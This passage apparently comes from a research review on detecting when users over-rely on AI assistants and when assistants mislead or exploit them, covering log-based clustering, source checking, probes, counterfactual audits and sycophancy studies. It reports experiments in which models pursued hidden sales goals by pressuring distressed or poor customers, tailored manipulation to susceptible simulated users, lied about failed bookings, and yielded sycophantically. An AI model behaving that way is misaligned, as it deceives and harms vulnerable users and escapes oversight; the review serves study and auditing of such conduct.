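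For the article and the trip, the overreliance score is the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. For the quiz, the researchers measured how many places each item was from its position in the experts' ranking, on average. They subtracted a participant's error without the chatbot from the error with it, which gives a difference D, and rescaled that:

overreliance = (D − lowest D in the group) / (highest D in the group − lowest D in the group)

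A score of 0 therefore goes to whoever the chatbot harmed least (or helped most), and doesn't mean the chatbot had no influence. If D ranged from −1 to 3, someone who did equally well both times would score 0.25.

The other two scores have a different weakness. Someone who writes a short summary or a thin itinerary can believe everything the chatbot wrote and still score low, because there is little room for the planted errors. Someone who pastes in whole paragraphs will tend to score higher, because the pasted text includes the errors. The scoring method therefore creates some link between copying and overreliance.

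### From clicks to clusters

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, highlighting, deleting, page switches and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 logs for the quiz, 70 for the article and 60 for the trip.

They turned each event into 37 numbers for its type, time, page and details such as the length of a pasted text. Then they cut the logs into windows of six lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds, starting a new window every second. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild the original from the compressed version, turned the events in each window into a vector of 64 numbers. Similar sequences tend to get similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm then grouped vectors that lay close together.

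This produced 154 clusters across all tasks and window lengths. The researchers formed the clusters from training data, then assigned separate test data to them and kept the 54 clusters in which the two sets had similar overreliance scores. In 18 of the 54, scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The researchers read typical sequences from these clusters alongside participants' accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns.

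| Pattern | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 copy-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | 1–3 a minute, sometimes with editing afterwards | 32 |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Did not appear | Scrolling and pausing on the task page, starting about 16–17 seconds in | 22 (article), 13 (trip) |
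| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | 3–4 page switches in 10 seconds, with one look per item | One look at the answer, then several items in a row | 25 |
| Finding and editing text | Article | Fast scrolling to an obvious place, then a long copy or paste | Clicking on specific places, typing and deleting | 34 |
| Hesitating before a follow-up question | Quiz | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting in the chat | Did not appear | 9 |

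The participant counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives 36 for copying, 11 for reading the trip task first, 24 for returning to the chatbot and 36 for finding and editing text. No pattern appeared in all three tasks, so it is unclear how many would also appear with a question about pensions.

Reading the task first plausibly protects users, because it gives them some of the knowledge they need to catch an error. One participant with a low score reported having "a rough outline in my mind". Another, with a high score, had the chatbot summarise the article and, after a rough review, found the summary "basically consistent with the article".

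### Doubt that ended in agreement

The nine participants who showed the hesitation pattern were in a cluster with high overreliance scores. This is surprising, because a user who stops and questions the chatbot ought to be harder to mislead. Follow-up questions in that cluster included "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to taking matches. One participant reported having discussed the reasons for disagreeing with the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

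Liu and colleagues suggest that these users noticed that something might be wrong but failed to consult an outside source. This interpretation is doubtful because the quiz rules did not allow outside sources. A participant with doubts could rely on their own judgement or ask the chatbot, which had instructions to defend the wrong ranking, so asking could only expose them to more arguments for it. With an assistant that corrects itself when challenged, the same question might have led to a better ranking.

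The pattern includes typing in the chat window, so it also misses people who rightly distrusted the ranking and kept their own without typing anything. We therefore can't estimate how often doubt ends in agreement from the nine people who took their doubts back to the chatbot.

The log alone also doesn't show whether a user is doubtful or just writing, since many people pause, type and delete when they compose a first question. The researchers checked the messages to confirm that users were asking follow-up questions. An assistant could look for a more specific sequence in the conversation, in which the user objects, the assistant defends the same claim at greater length and the user then agrees. In the pension case, the man might write "my colleague says it counts as income", get a second confident explanation and reply "ok, thanks". But the same sequence occurs when an assistant talks someone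 out of a mistake.

### Testing the clusters

Each window gets its participant's score for the whole task. If someone copies four false prices in the third minute and carefully checks opening hours in the twelfth, both windows get the same high score, so the checking counts as the behaviour of an overreliant user. The clusters can show what people with high scores tend to do over 15 minutes, but not when those people accepted errors.

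Because the windows overlap, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A full 15-minute log contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, each sharing 59 seconds with the next. Sixty participants would supply about 50,000 windows but only 60 separate scores. If a test treats the windows as independent, differences between clusters will appear statistically significant far too easily. Liu and colleagues describe no correction for this.

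The step from 154 clusters to 54 has another flaw. To pass, a cluster had to show no significant difference between its training and test scores (p > 0.05), but a significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data. For example, a hypothetical cluster with ten training windows averaging 0.60 and ten test windows averaging 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 0.25, would pass with a p-value of about 0.3. The researchers also required the two averages to be within 0.15 of each other. This is a better kind of rule because it limits the size of the difference directly, but 0.15 is rather generous on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hypothetical cluster would meet this requirement too.

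How the researchers divided the data also matters. If they divided it by window, seconds 300 to 360 of one person's log could be in the training data and seconds 301 to 361 in the test data. These windows would be nearly identical and have the same score, so the two sets would agree almost automatically. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues describe a check that left out one participant at a time, but only for the autoencoder, which never used the overreliance scores. For the clusters, they mention separate training and test data without saying whether one person's windows could be in both. They call the clusters that passed "stable across users", which would be justified only if they had kept each person's data in a single set.

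The paper proposes interventions that each pattern could trigger, but it doesn't claim to provide a detector and describes its data as "insufficient to develop a predictive model". It also lists other explanations for the patterns. The time limit may have made careful people copy and skim. Writing prompts and reading replies takes effort, so people may have simplified the work regardless of how much they trusted the chatbot. Some may have had little motivation, or not known that chatbots make things up. Novices may have had no basis for rejecting an error.

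Some of the copying may also have been obedience, since participants were told to use the chatbot. The study had no group with an accurate chatbot, for whom five pastes a minute could have been an efficient way to plan a trip.

The team has released its dataset, so other researchers could leave out whole participants and try to predict their scores from the patterns. They should compare the result with a prediction based only on how much text each person pasted. If the clusters predicted scores no better than that, the autoencoder would have added little.

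### Quick and slow decisions

Acceptance latency is the time between seeing an answer and accepting it. Recent experiments give conflicting evidence about what slow acceptance means, although it may seem to show more care than quick acceptance.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They kept more of their own right answers but also missed more chances to correct their wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in acceptance bias, with no clear sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

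*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) appears to have found the opposite. Participants stated a belief on a slider, saw an AI recommendation and could then adjust the slider. Those who took longer after the recommendation were more likely to change their belief, and changed it by more. The time they took to state their first belief predicted neither. The paper warns against a causal reading, because the time after the advice partly results from deciding whether and how far to move the slider. The longer times may therefore reflect the change of mind itself, including the time spent moving the slider.

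A third experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), casts doubt on the idea that slower users are less likely to be misled. People responded most slowly to the most persuasive explanations. Yet explanations increased reliance largely on trials where the AI was wrong, so people seem to have become worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Response times varied widely, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Timing began once the whole explanation had appeared, so people may have spent some of the extra time reading it.

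Very short times are easier to interpret because they limit how much a person can have read. At a typical 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read. Someone who replies "great, I'll do that" after ten seconds has probably read about 40 words and not studied the rest, unless they were reading while the text appeared. They may still have been right to trust the first sentence.

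### Opening the sources

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking whether users click on sources and ask follow-up questions. It suggests that high reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures look fine. For instance, if the assistant was right every time, the count of accepted errors would be zero however little users checked.

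Users rarely click on references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. They hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each assistant's references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they were explicitly told to evaluate accuracy, so people who just want an answer may well click less.

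When most people don't open the links, not opening them reveals little about any one user. Unopened links can still influence people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people may treat the presence of sources as a sign of credibility and accept the answer without opening them.

People may also check answers outside the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could open a Google search with a button on each page or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. For all six questions, 82 participants opened at least one non-AI website, while 63 never opened one. Links provided by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited, so a log of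 clicks on those links would have missed nearly all the checking.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on the person, not on whether the chatbot was right. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had more than 90% lower odds of opening an ordinary website, although all participants rated their trust only after the task, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Participants checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But a visit to another website mainly indicated that the user tended to check, not that the answer was wrong.

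Checking did not reliably help either. People who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up support for the chatbot's mistake. People who consulted more AI tools got more questions right overall, but the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than usual. The difference may therefore be due to the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion.

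In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these possibilities into scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Verification can also fail to find the error. Few of the studies they reviewed measured scepticism directly, and they suggest that traces such as source consultation "may offer a more direct window". But in the extension's records, someone who checks every answer out of habit leaves the same trace as someone who doubts a particular answer.

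A user can also become easier to sway without checking answers any less. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one, with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. The researchers emphasise that the effect on agreement was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth probably made people more willing to agree in general.

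### Gaze and physiological measures

A mouse log shows little about someone who reads carefully without moving the mouse. An eye tracker could show whether the user looked at the sentence with the error, how long they spent on it and whether they went back to it.

*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) tested an assistant that used eye tracking to analyse how people read a text. Participants rated its analysis as more accurate than one made without gaze data (5.50 against 4.31 on average) and more personalised (5.50 against 3.94). In a direct comparison, 23 of 36 people preferred the summary based on eye tracking, but that majority could easily be due to chance. These are opinions about the analysis, so they don't show whether eye tracking can detect when someone is about to believe an error. People who think a gaze-aware assistant is more accurate may also become more likely to accept its mistakes.

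Liu and colleagues suggest that future work use eye tracking, heart rate, skin conductance and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a common measure of arousal. The man with the pension might well sweat while reading about his 40,000, but skin conductance wouldn't show whether he was doubting the answer or worrying about the loan. As with estimates of a user's knowledge, researchers would need to test whether the readings predict who accepts wrong answers.

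### What a deployed assistant can observe

The language model behind an assistant normally receives the text of the conversation and whatever else the developer passes on. The assistant's web page can record more, but not everything the user does elsewhere.

| Signal | What an ordinary chat page could record |
|---|---|
| Objections and follow-up questions | The full text |
| Time before the next message | The time, but not how the user spent it |
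| Typing and deleting in the message box | Yes |
| Copying from the answer | Yes |
| Pasting and editing in another program | No |
| Reading the task or letter in another window | No |
| Switching to another tab | That the user left and came back, but not where they went |
| Opening the assistant's own links | The click, but not what the user read there |
| Searching on other websites | No |
| Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance | Only with a camera or sensor and the user's permission |

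An assistant inside a word processor or browser could observe more of this, including what users do with the text they copy. An ordinary chat page would miss much of the behaviour that distinguished low from high overreliance in the study by Liu and colleagues, such as reading the task first and editing after pasting. It could record that a user copied three paragraphs but not that they then corrected two. It also couldn't distinguish a user who looks everything up in another tab from one who never opens a source. The hesitation pattern is the easiest of the five for a chat page to follow, because the typing, deleting and question all happen in the chat, but it is also the one with the fewest participants.

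## Telling whether the system is misleading or exploiting the user

Suppose two pension companies run chat assistants, and both tell the man that his early withdrawal is tax-free. The first company's assistant makes this mistake with everyone. The second company earns a fee on withdrawals, and its assistant makes the mistake mostly with people who say they need money. With either assistant, the man would start out equally sure, ask the same question, read at the same speed and copy the same sentence, so a detector that observes only the user can't tell the exploitative assistant from the unreliable one.

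A detector that looks only at a user's behavior can't show that the assistant misled them, because they might have acted the same way after a correct answer. Showing that the assistant misled or exploited the user also requires examining its answer, and exploitation requires that the answer worked against the user's interests. Some legal bans cover exploitation but not ordinary error. "Interests" here roughly follows Shi and colleagues, who define manipulative steering as predictably moving users away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests.

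Asking users whether an assistant helped them isn't enough to tell whether it misled or exploited them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

An answer can mislead without containing a false statement, so checking every sentence for errors isn't enough. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule while a GPT model supplied examples. All the examples fitted the true rule, but the model tended to choose ones that also fitted the person's guess. Among the 105 people who used the model with its default behaviour, average confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. According to the paper, this behaviour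 also made people less likely to discover the rule.

### Manipulative text and changed beliefs

The simplest way to find out whether a conversation changed a belief is to ask about the belief before and after. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, and call their framework and dataset PUPPET. Each participant picked an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For "Should I start investing?", the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The researchers assigned them at random to six conditions.

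| Condition | GPT-4o's hidden goal | Replies tailored to the participant's profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | Yes |
| 2 | Prosocial | Yes |
| 3 | Harmful | No |
| 4 | Prosocial | No |
| 5 | None | Yes |
| 6 | None | No |

In the first four conditions, the model could use a manipulative tactic at each turn, such as guilt, scarcity or an appeal to authority. A harmful goal might be selling something or making the user more dependent on the assistant.

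Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful goal (odds ratio 2.01), so the hidden goals did influence people. However, most of the statements were matters of opinion with no correct rating. The belief shift therefore measures how much the conversation changed someone's rating, and a rating could change a lot for good reasons.

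Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had moved people most. They took the instructions from several such tools, had GPT-4o apply them to all 1,035 conversations, and compared the scores with the size of each shift. Of the nine scores, the overall persuasiveness rating from the PersuSafety benchmark correlated most strongly with the shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.137. This correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04.

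These tools may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which is what their designers built them to do, since manipulation can fail and people can also be persuaded by honest messages. The comparison was also hard because it counted shifts in both directions and included the neutral conversations. If people moved the slider partly at random, no detector could have predicted the size of the shift very well. Still, a high manipulation score doesn't show that the user's belief has changed.

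*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often models used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. According to Jiang and colleagues, the experiments involved 10,101 people, and how often a model used these techniques did not reliably predict how successful it was at changing beliefs and behaviour.

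### How much better than predicting no change?

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers call moderate but genuine predictive ability. For comparison, a rule that predicts no change for anybody has an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the shifts. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, is close to the shifts' standard deviation of about 22.

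| Prediction | Correlation with the real shift | Root-mean-square error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change for anybody | Undefined | about 22.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o improved on the no-change rule by about a tenth. By average error, DeepSeek tied with it and the other two did worse. All four are old models, and newer ones may do better.

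Even the correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers calculated the real shift as the second rating minus the first, and the predicted shift as the predicted second rating minus the same first rating, so the two will tend to correlate even if the model ignores the conversation. For example, a model that predicts a second rating of 50 for everybody predicts a fall for people who start above 50 and a rise for people who start below 50. It will often be right, because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise.

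If the first and second ratings are equally spread out, the correlation that this model would achieve is

correlation = (standard deviation of the shifts) / (2 × standard deviation of the ratings)

Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. With a standard deviation of 22.4 for the shifts, the correlation is 22.4/58, or about 0.39, which is within the range of the four language models. Moving everyone's rating about 30% of the way towards the group's average is more cautious than always answering 50, which would produce large errors. This rule would have a root-mean-square error of roughly 20.7, better than three of the four language models and slightly worse than GPT-4o.

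This calculation assumes an even spread, so it doesn't prove that the first rating alone would predict as well as the models, but it does show that the published figures can't rule that out. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation alone carries meaningful signal, but their models were also given the first rating, and the researchers report no prediction based only on that rating. They have released the data, so anyone could fit a model to the first rating alone and check how much the conversation adds.

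Adding a profile of the participant's age, education, personality scores and moral values to what the models received made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation went from 0.460 to 0.453 and DeepSeek's from 0.384 to 0.424, while the other two models' correlations barely changed. Collecting such private information about the user would therefore have improved a detector very little here.

### Reading a model's internal state

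Anyone who can run an open model can look inside it as well as at its answers. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from them. For a yes-or-no property, the probe calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights that researchers fit to labelled examples while leaving the model itself unchanged. The probe is cheap to run because it only needs a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already calculated.

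Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained such probes to recognise whether one speaker had persuaded another. They used the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on roughly 100 invented dialogues with persuasion and 100 without. On a separate set of machine-written dialogues, the probe perfectly separated persuaded from unpersuaded speakers one turn before the end. On real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate, and later turns made it less accurate. In one conversation, the estimated chance of persuasion fell when the listener refused and then rose again at "Have a nice day!"

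The probe therefore seems to detect agreement that the listener has already expressed. It could detect that the man wrote "ok, thanks" after a wrong answer, but not that the answer was wrong. The probed model also took no part in the conversations, so its activations show what a reader could extract from the text, not what the persuader was trying to do.

Jaipersaud and colleagues also used probes to estimate the listener's personality. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism picked out many of the people who would not be persuaded by the third to fifth turn. But high agreeableness and low neuroticism were poor guides to who would be persuaded, so these estimates would be of little help in finding vulnerable users.

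Other probes detect a user model, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as the set of inferences a language model makes about its user. If a model treats users differently based on their education, it presumably represents their education somewhere. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes on a Llama 2 model could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with 94% to 98% accuracy.

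*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that such figures don't establish that the model has a user model, because a simple classifier that counted words and short strings of letters, without using a language model, did about as well.

| User attribute | Probe on the model's activations | Counts of words and letters |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
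| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The model may still have inferred these attributes, but the probes could have succeeded merely because the activations preserve the wording. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

An assistant may have a real model of the user that doesn't affect its answers. Researchers can test this by changing the user model and checking whether the answers change, a method called steering. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for 13 user attributes in three open models. The researchers take the average internal state for one kind of user, subtract it from the average for another kind, and add the difference to the model's internal state while it writes. If the pension answer got worse when they pushed the model towards "little education", the model's estimate of the user's education would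 be affecting its advice.

### Changing only the user

People without access to a model's internals can run a similar experiment called a counterfactual audit. They send the same request many times, change only what it reveals about the user, and compare the answers.

Suppose an auditor asks the second pension company's assistant whether an early withdrawal is tax-free. The auditor sends the question 400 times with "I need this money by Friday" added and 400 times with "I'm in no hurry for this money" added, each time in a fresh conversation. The tax rule is the same in both cases, but the assistant gives 72 wrong answers (18%) to the hurried version and 40 (10%) to the other. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 13. With only 20 conversations per version, the same percentages would give an interval from about −13 to +29, so a user who tries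 both wordings a few times will learn almost nothing about whether the assistant treats hurried users differently.

Combining the audit's error rates with results from the user studies in earlier sections gives an estimate of how many users the assistant misleads. Suppose a wrong answer misleads 80% of hurried users who get one and 60% of the others. The assistant then misleads 14.4% of hurried users (0.18 × 0.80) and 6% of the others (0.10 × 0.60), a gap of 8.4 points. If it gave both groups wrong answers 10% of the time, the gap would be 2 points. Those 2 points come from the hurried users' greater vulnerability, and the remaining 6.4 come from the assistant's extra wrong answers to them.

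A difference in answers is suspicious only if the answer should have stayed the same. In one of 60 test cases from *DailySafe* (2026), a driver wants to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The vehicle is 2.26 metres tall in one version and 2.00 metres in the other, so the answer should change. In such pairs, four recent models dropped their objection once the risk was gone in 70% to 83% of the cases where they had objected. The tax question is easy to audit because being in a hurry doesn't affect the rule. Advice on whether someone should withdraw the money at all is harder to audit, because good advice depends on how badly they need it.

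The auditor also still has to rule out innocent explanations. The assistant might give hurried people shorter answers, and shorter answers might leave out the exception that applies to them. That would be a real fault, but nobody would be profiting from it. If the auditor can also control the company's instructions, a second comparison helps. Suppose that without an instruction to encourage withdrawals, the wrong-answer rates fall to 6% for hurried users and 5% for the others. The instruction's extra effect on hurried users is then

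(18 − 6) − (10 − 5) = 7 percentage points

This difference in differences removes both the effect that the instruction has on everyone and any difference that existed without it. Anyone with an account can run the first test, but only the company or somebody with a copy of its system can run this second one.

### Agreeing with the user

Auditors can also vary the user's opinion, which is the usual way to measure sycophancy. If an assistant gives a false answer only when the user has already stated it, the user's belief has affected the answer. But the user's belief can also be evidence, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from reasonable updating by attributing the same belief first to a third party and then to the user. For example, an assistant might give a 70% chance that the man's withdrawal counts as income. If it drops to 60% when told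 that a friend thinks the money is tax-free, and to 40% when told that the man himself thinks so, the first 10 points look like ordinary use of evidence and the other 20 look like sycophancy. (If the man has read his provider's letter and the friend has not, part of the 20 may be reasonable too.) *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares more sources, attributing answers to users, friends, experts and reference works, and states in some prompts how reliable the source is.

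A model may also give in to a user's objection because its own answer was uncertain. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separated out the questions on which models were completely certain. On economics questions, Mistral 3.2 24B gave in 19.8% of the time overall but 13.5% of the time when it was certain. For Qwen 2.5 32B on medical diagnosis, the rates were 52.3% and 48.9%. Uncertainty therefore explained a good part of Mistral's yielding but little of Qwen's.

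The evidence is mixed on whether models agree more with users who sound surer. *SWAY* (2026) scores how far a model leans towards the view built into the user's wording, at low, medium and high levels of commitment. On three datasets, the average score was positive at all three levels, meaning that models leaned towards the user's view. But in one type of sentence, a Llama model scored 0.33, 1.55 and 1.03 as commitment rose, so it leaned furthest towards the user's view at the medium level. In another, Claude Sonnet scored 0.17, −0.05 and −0.53, so it leaned furthest away from the user's view at the high level. A tentative user and a certain one may therefore get different answers to the same question, but which one gets the worse answer depends on the model and the phrasing.

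### Worse answers for some users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answer differently depending on who the user appears to be. They put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science or common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when there was no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's drop in accuracy was not significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and about 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

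This is unequal treatment that falls on people who may be least able to notice an error, but it isn't evidence of exploitation, since nobody gained from the wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies, most of which a language model wrote, were caricatures, and real users rarely introduce themselves that way. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares several ways of signalling the same kind of person and gets different results from them. The results of an audit that uses only one kind of biography may therefore reflect the biography more than how the assistant treats the group. The three models are also long out of date, so we can't assume the gaps are the same size in current assistants.

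Giving every user the same answer doesn't make it equally safe for all of them. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) had evaluators score health and financial advice with and without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, Claude Sonnet 4's advice scored about 3 out of 7 when the evaluators knew the user's circumstances, and almost 4 when the prompt also gave the model some of those circumstances. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) likewise reports that a language-model judge rated real conversations as less safe when it knew the user's health profile, although its instructions allowed it to lower scores for vulnerable users. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended the herbicide paraquat to an untrained user without mentioning that it is highly toxic or requires protective equipment. The same answer might not have harmed a trained farmer.

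### When the company has a goal

Jiang and colleagues ran the most complete counterfactual audit so far of whether assistants exploit what customers tell them. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether an airline customer should take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. They asked each model which option it recommended, kept the cases in which it had a clear preference, and made the other option the company's goal. The customer then either disclosed distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask, or stated the opposite. Without a company goal, one model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended it to a customer who was short of money, "considering how tight things are right now".

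The audit covered 15 models and 619,600 replies. Two other language models classified each reply by whether it pushed the company's option and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept. Jiang and colleagues then calculated the same difference in differences as in the pension example, using the share of exploitative replies instead of the share of wrong answers. Fourteen models followed the company's goal, and twelve used customers' distress or lack of money to promote it.

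Across the nine open models, the goal raised the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who had plenty. It raised the share by 3.4 points less for customers who said they knew little about the subject than for more knowledgeable ones, perhaps because "since you know how this works" is an easy way to flatter the latter. Having nobody to ask made no clear difference.

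The effects varied widely between models. For the newest Gemini model, they were 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money. GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the company's option, but less often to customers who lacked money than to those who didn't. GPT-6.1-sol followed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. An assistant with a sales goal evidently doesn't have to use a customer's weakness against them.

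Because the researchers set the goal themselves and changed one sentence at a time, these results come close to showing exploitation. They fall short because the audit used the model's own preference, which can be wrong, as a stand-in for the customer's interest. The audit also involved no real customers, so it can't show how many would have taken the voucher.

### Targeting that nobody asked for

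A system can learn to exploit users without a company instructing it to. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up for sensible advice, but a minority gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge.

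Even when only 2% of users were in that minority, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and to encourage only them. Training rewards the model for telling the groups apart, however small the minority is, because it then gets good ratings from both. Treating all users alike would lose the good ratings of the other 98% if the model encouraged everyone, or of the 2% if it encouraged nobody.

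Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same on them as before, because they don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. The researchers also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

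Williams and colleagues used a small model, simulated users and deliberately exaggerated situations, so their experiment shows that such targeting can arise but doesn't measure how often it does. Auditors would find this behaviour only if their tests included the kind of vulnerable user the model has learned to target, and they may not know in advance which kind that is.

### Judging a single conversation

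A regulator reading a complaint usually has one transcript and can't rerun the conversation with a different user. Jiang and colleagues used their labelled replies to test how well exploitation can be detected from a transcript. Their best detector used both the customer's message and the reply, and distinguished exploitative sales pushes from other pushes with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models given only an instruction reached at most 62%. These figures measure agreement with the two language models that supplied the labels, although the labels also matched the judgement of two human annotators well.

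The detector worked less well for customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, the people who most needed it. On replies from the open models, it missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at these customers, compared with 8% to 16% when the customer had stated the opposite. Sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's distress, which probably makes them harder to tell apart.

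Telling whether a company was behind the push was even harder, because models sometimes push an option on their own. The researchers measured how often a detector ranked a push that came from a company goal above one that did not, with 50% as chance. Detectors trained on openly stated goals scored 94% to 98% when the company hadn't told the assistant to hide its goal. When it had, they scored 61% for the open models and 53% for the closed ones. Two human annotators did little better, correctly classifying 56% and 66% of 50 such replies.

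Adding replies with hidden goals to the training data raised the detector's result on closed models from 53% to 84%. The detector still reached 82% when its training data included two other hiding styles but not the one being tested. A regulator could therefore train a detector on open models with various hidden goals and use it to choose which assistants to audit. To hold a company responsible, the regulator would still want to see the instructions the company gave its assistant.

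## Why the signals are hard to measure

Whether a user is vulnerable to a wrong answer about his pension depends on how what he believes after reading it compares with what he would have believed if he had never asked. Any test of a signal meant to reveal that vulnerability depends on the same comparison, but no document records what he would have believed. A regulator who obtains the company's instructions to its assistant can learn from them only what the company told the assistant to do.

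### What the user would have believed otherwise

Researchers cannot observe both what a person believes after getting a wrong answer and what the same person would have believed without it. *Response heterogeneity* (Norbury and Seymour, 2018) describes the same problem in medicine. To predict who will benefit from an antidepressant, researchers often label every patient who improved on the drug a "responder" and train a model to predict the label. But some of those patients would have improved on a placebo. Labeling every user who holds a false belief "vulnerable" is the same mistake, because some of them would have held that belief without the wrong answer.

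Randomly assigning who sees a wrong answer lets researchers measure its average effect, but not identify which people it misled. Suppose 70 of 100 people get a yes-or-no tax question wrong after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 40 of another 100 who see no answer. The wrong answer raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. If it never pushed anyone towards the truth, it misled 30 of the 70, and the other 40 would have been wrong anyway. But if some people react against whatever the assistant tells them, the same results could also mean that it misled as many as 60 people and led 30 others to answer correctly when they would otherwise have been wrong.

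In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people given wrong AI advice ended up agreeing with it about half the time, by a rough calculation, but they were only about 5 points less accurate than people given no advice.

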